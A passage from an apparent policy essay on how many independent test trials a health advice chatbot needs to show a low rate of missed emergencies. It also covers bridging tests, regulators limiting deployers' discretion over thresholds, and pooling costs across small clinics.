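| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size are good at finding common faults, but a system with a perfect score on 50 prompts could still miss one emergency in 18.

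A good system can easily fail the stricter test. If the chatbot's true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. After one miss, the service would need 473 trials in total to reach the same conclusion, and only if its plan had allowed for the extension. It can't keep adding trials until the system passes, because that gives a bad system extra chances.

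The trials must also be independent and resemble real calls. If staff write 60 emergencies and word each one five ways, the 300 trials won't be independent, because a chatbot that misses a stroke in one wording will probably miss it in others. If the correlation between results for different wordings of the same emergency is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth roughly 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent ones, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 3%.

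Running and grading 300 trials at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, as long as some of Singapore's pilot tests took from start to finish. Waiting for 300 real emergencies instead would take 15 months at a service that handled 20 a month, and nobody should let the chatbot handle them alone just to collect data.

A small deployer can therefore rarely prove a low rate of serious failures by itself, but it can run a bridging test. If a shared test has already shown a very low miss rate in thousands of emergencies, 50 local trials can check whether the rate is much higher in the new setting. The trials have a 95% chance of producing at least one miss if the local miss rate is 6%, but only about a 40% chance if it is 1%. The deployer would rely on the shared test for the precise figure and on its own test to detect a large difference.

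The managers could also ask less of the chatbot, for example by routing every caller who mentions chest pain, a weak arm or trouble breathing to a nurse before the chatbot answers. They would have to check that this rule works in both languages and that a nurse is always available. But they would no longer need to show that the chatbot recognises those emergencies on its own, so their claim about the chatbot would be narrower and much easier to support.

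### Local discretion as a loophole

A company given this much choice could pick local tests that it expects to pass, or explain away a bad result on a shared test by saying that its context is different. IMDA's guidance would not prevent this, because it leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds.

A regulator can close much of the loophole by limiting what deployers may decide. It could require every health advice line to pass a shared test for missed emergencies, and allow local tests only in addition to it. It could also require deployers to set their thresholds before testing, as Mukundan and colleagues recommend where feasible, and to report every result.

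Regulators could let deployers tighten safety thresholds freely but require them to ask before relaxing one. A flat ban on relaxing thresholds would go too far, because some clinics' patients have little other help. Such a clinic should have to show what happens to patients without the chatbot, because that evidence is harder to invent than a general appeal to local context. This would make some abuse harder, but only if the regulator has enough staff to read the explanations and reject the poor ones. Otherwise, deployers could still relax thresholds without good reason, and honest deployers would have more paperwork.

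### Deployers that cannot pay

The other objection is that small organisations can't afford any of this. At an assumed €60 an hour, the 50 to 100 hours typical of Singapore's pilot would cost €3,000 to €6,000. A hospital could afford that, but a clinic with four staff might not be able to, and it would have to repeat some of the work after each major update. If the rules required every deployer to run the full set of tests, large companies might be the only ones able to offer AI services.

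Pooling results would help. Five advice lines with the same system could each write and run 60 independent emergency trials in about ten hours. If the chatbot handled all 300 correctly, the services could be 95% confident that the average miss rate across the five was below about 1%. One of them could still have a higher rate, since its own 60 trials only rule out rates above about 5%. The pooled result is more convincing if the five services use the same medical pages and have similar callers.

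Large buyers can also move some of the cost to the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, especially for health and defence. A national health service that buys a chatbot for hundreds of clinics could also require the developer to report failure rates by language and type of conversation, and to supply a short bridging test with graded examples. Each clinic would then run the test and adjust the developer's rates to its own mix of patients.

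Some clinics will not have the resources for even that. Under the validity case, a clinic without enough evidence has to limit what it uses the chatbot for or not use it at all. It could let the chatbot book appointments and give opening hours, and leave medical questions to its staff until a larger service has tested the same system on similar patients.
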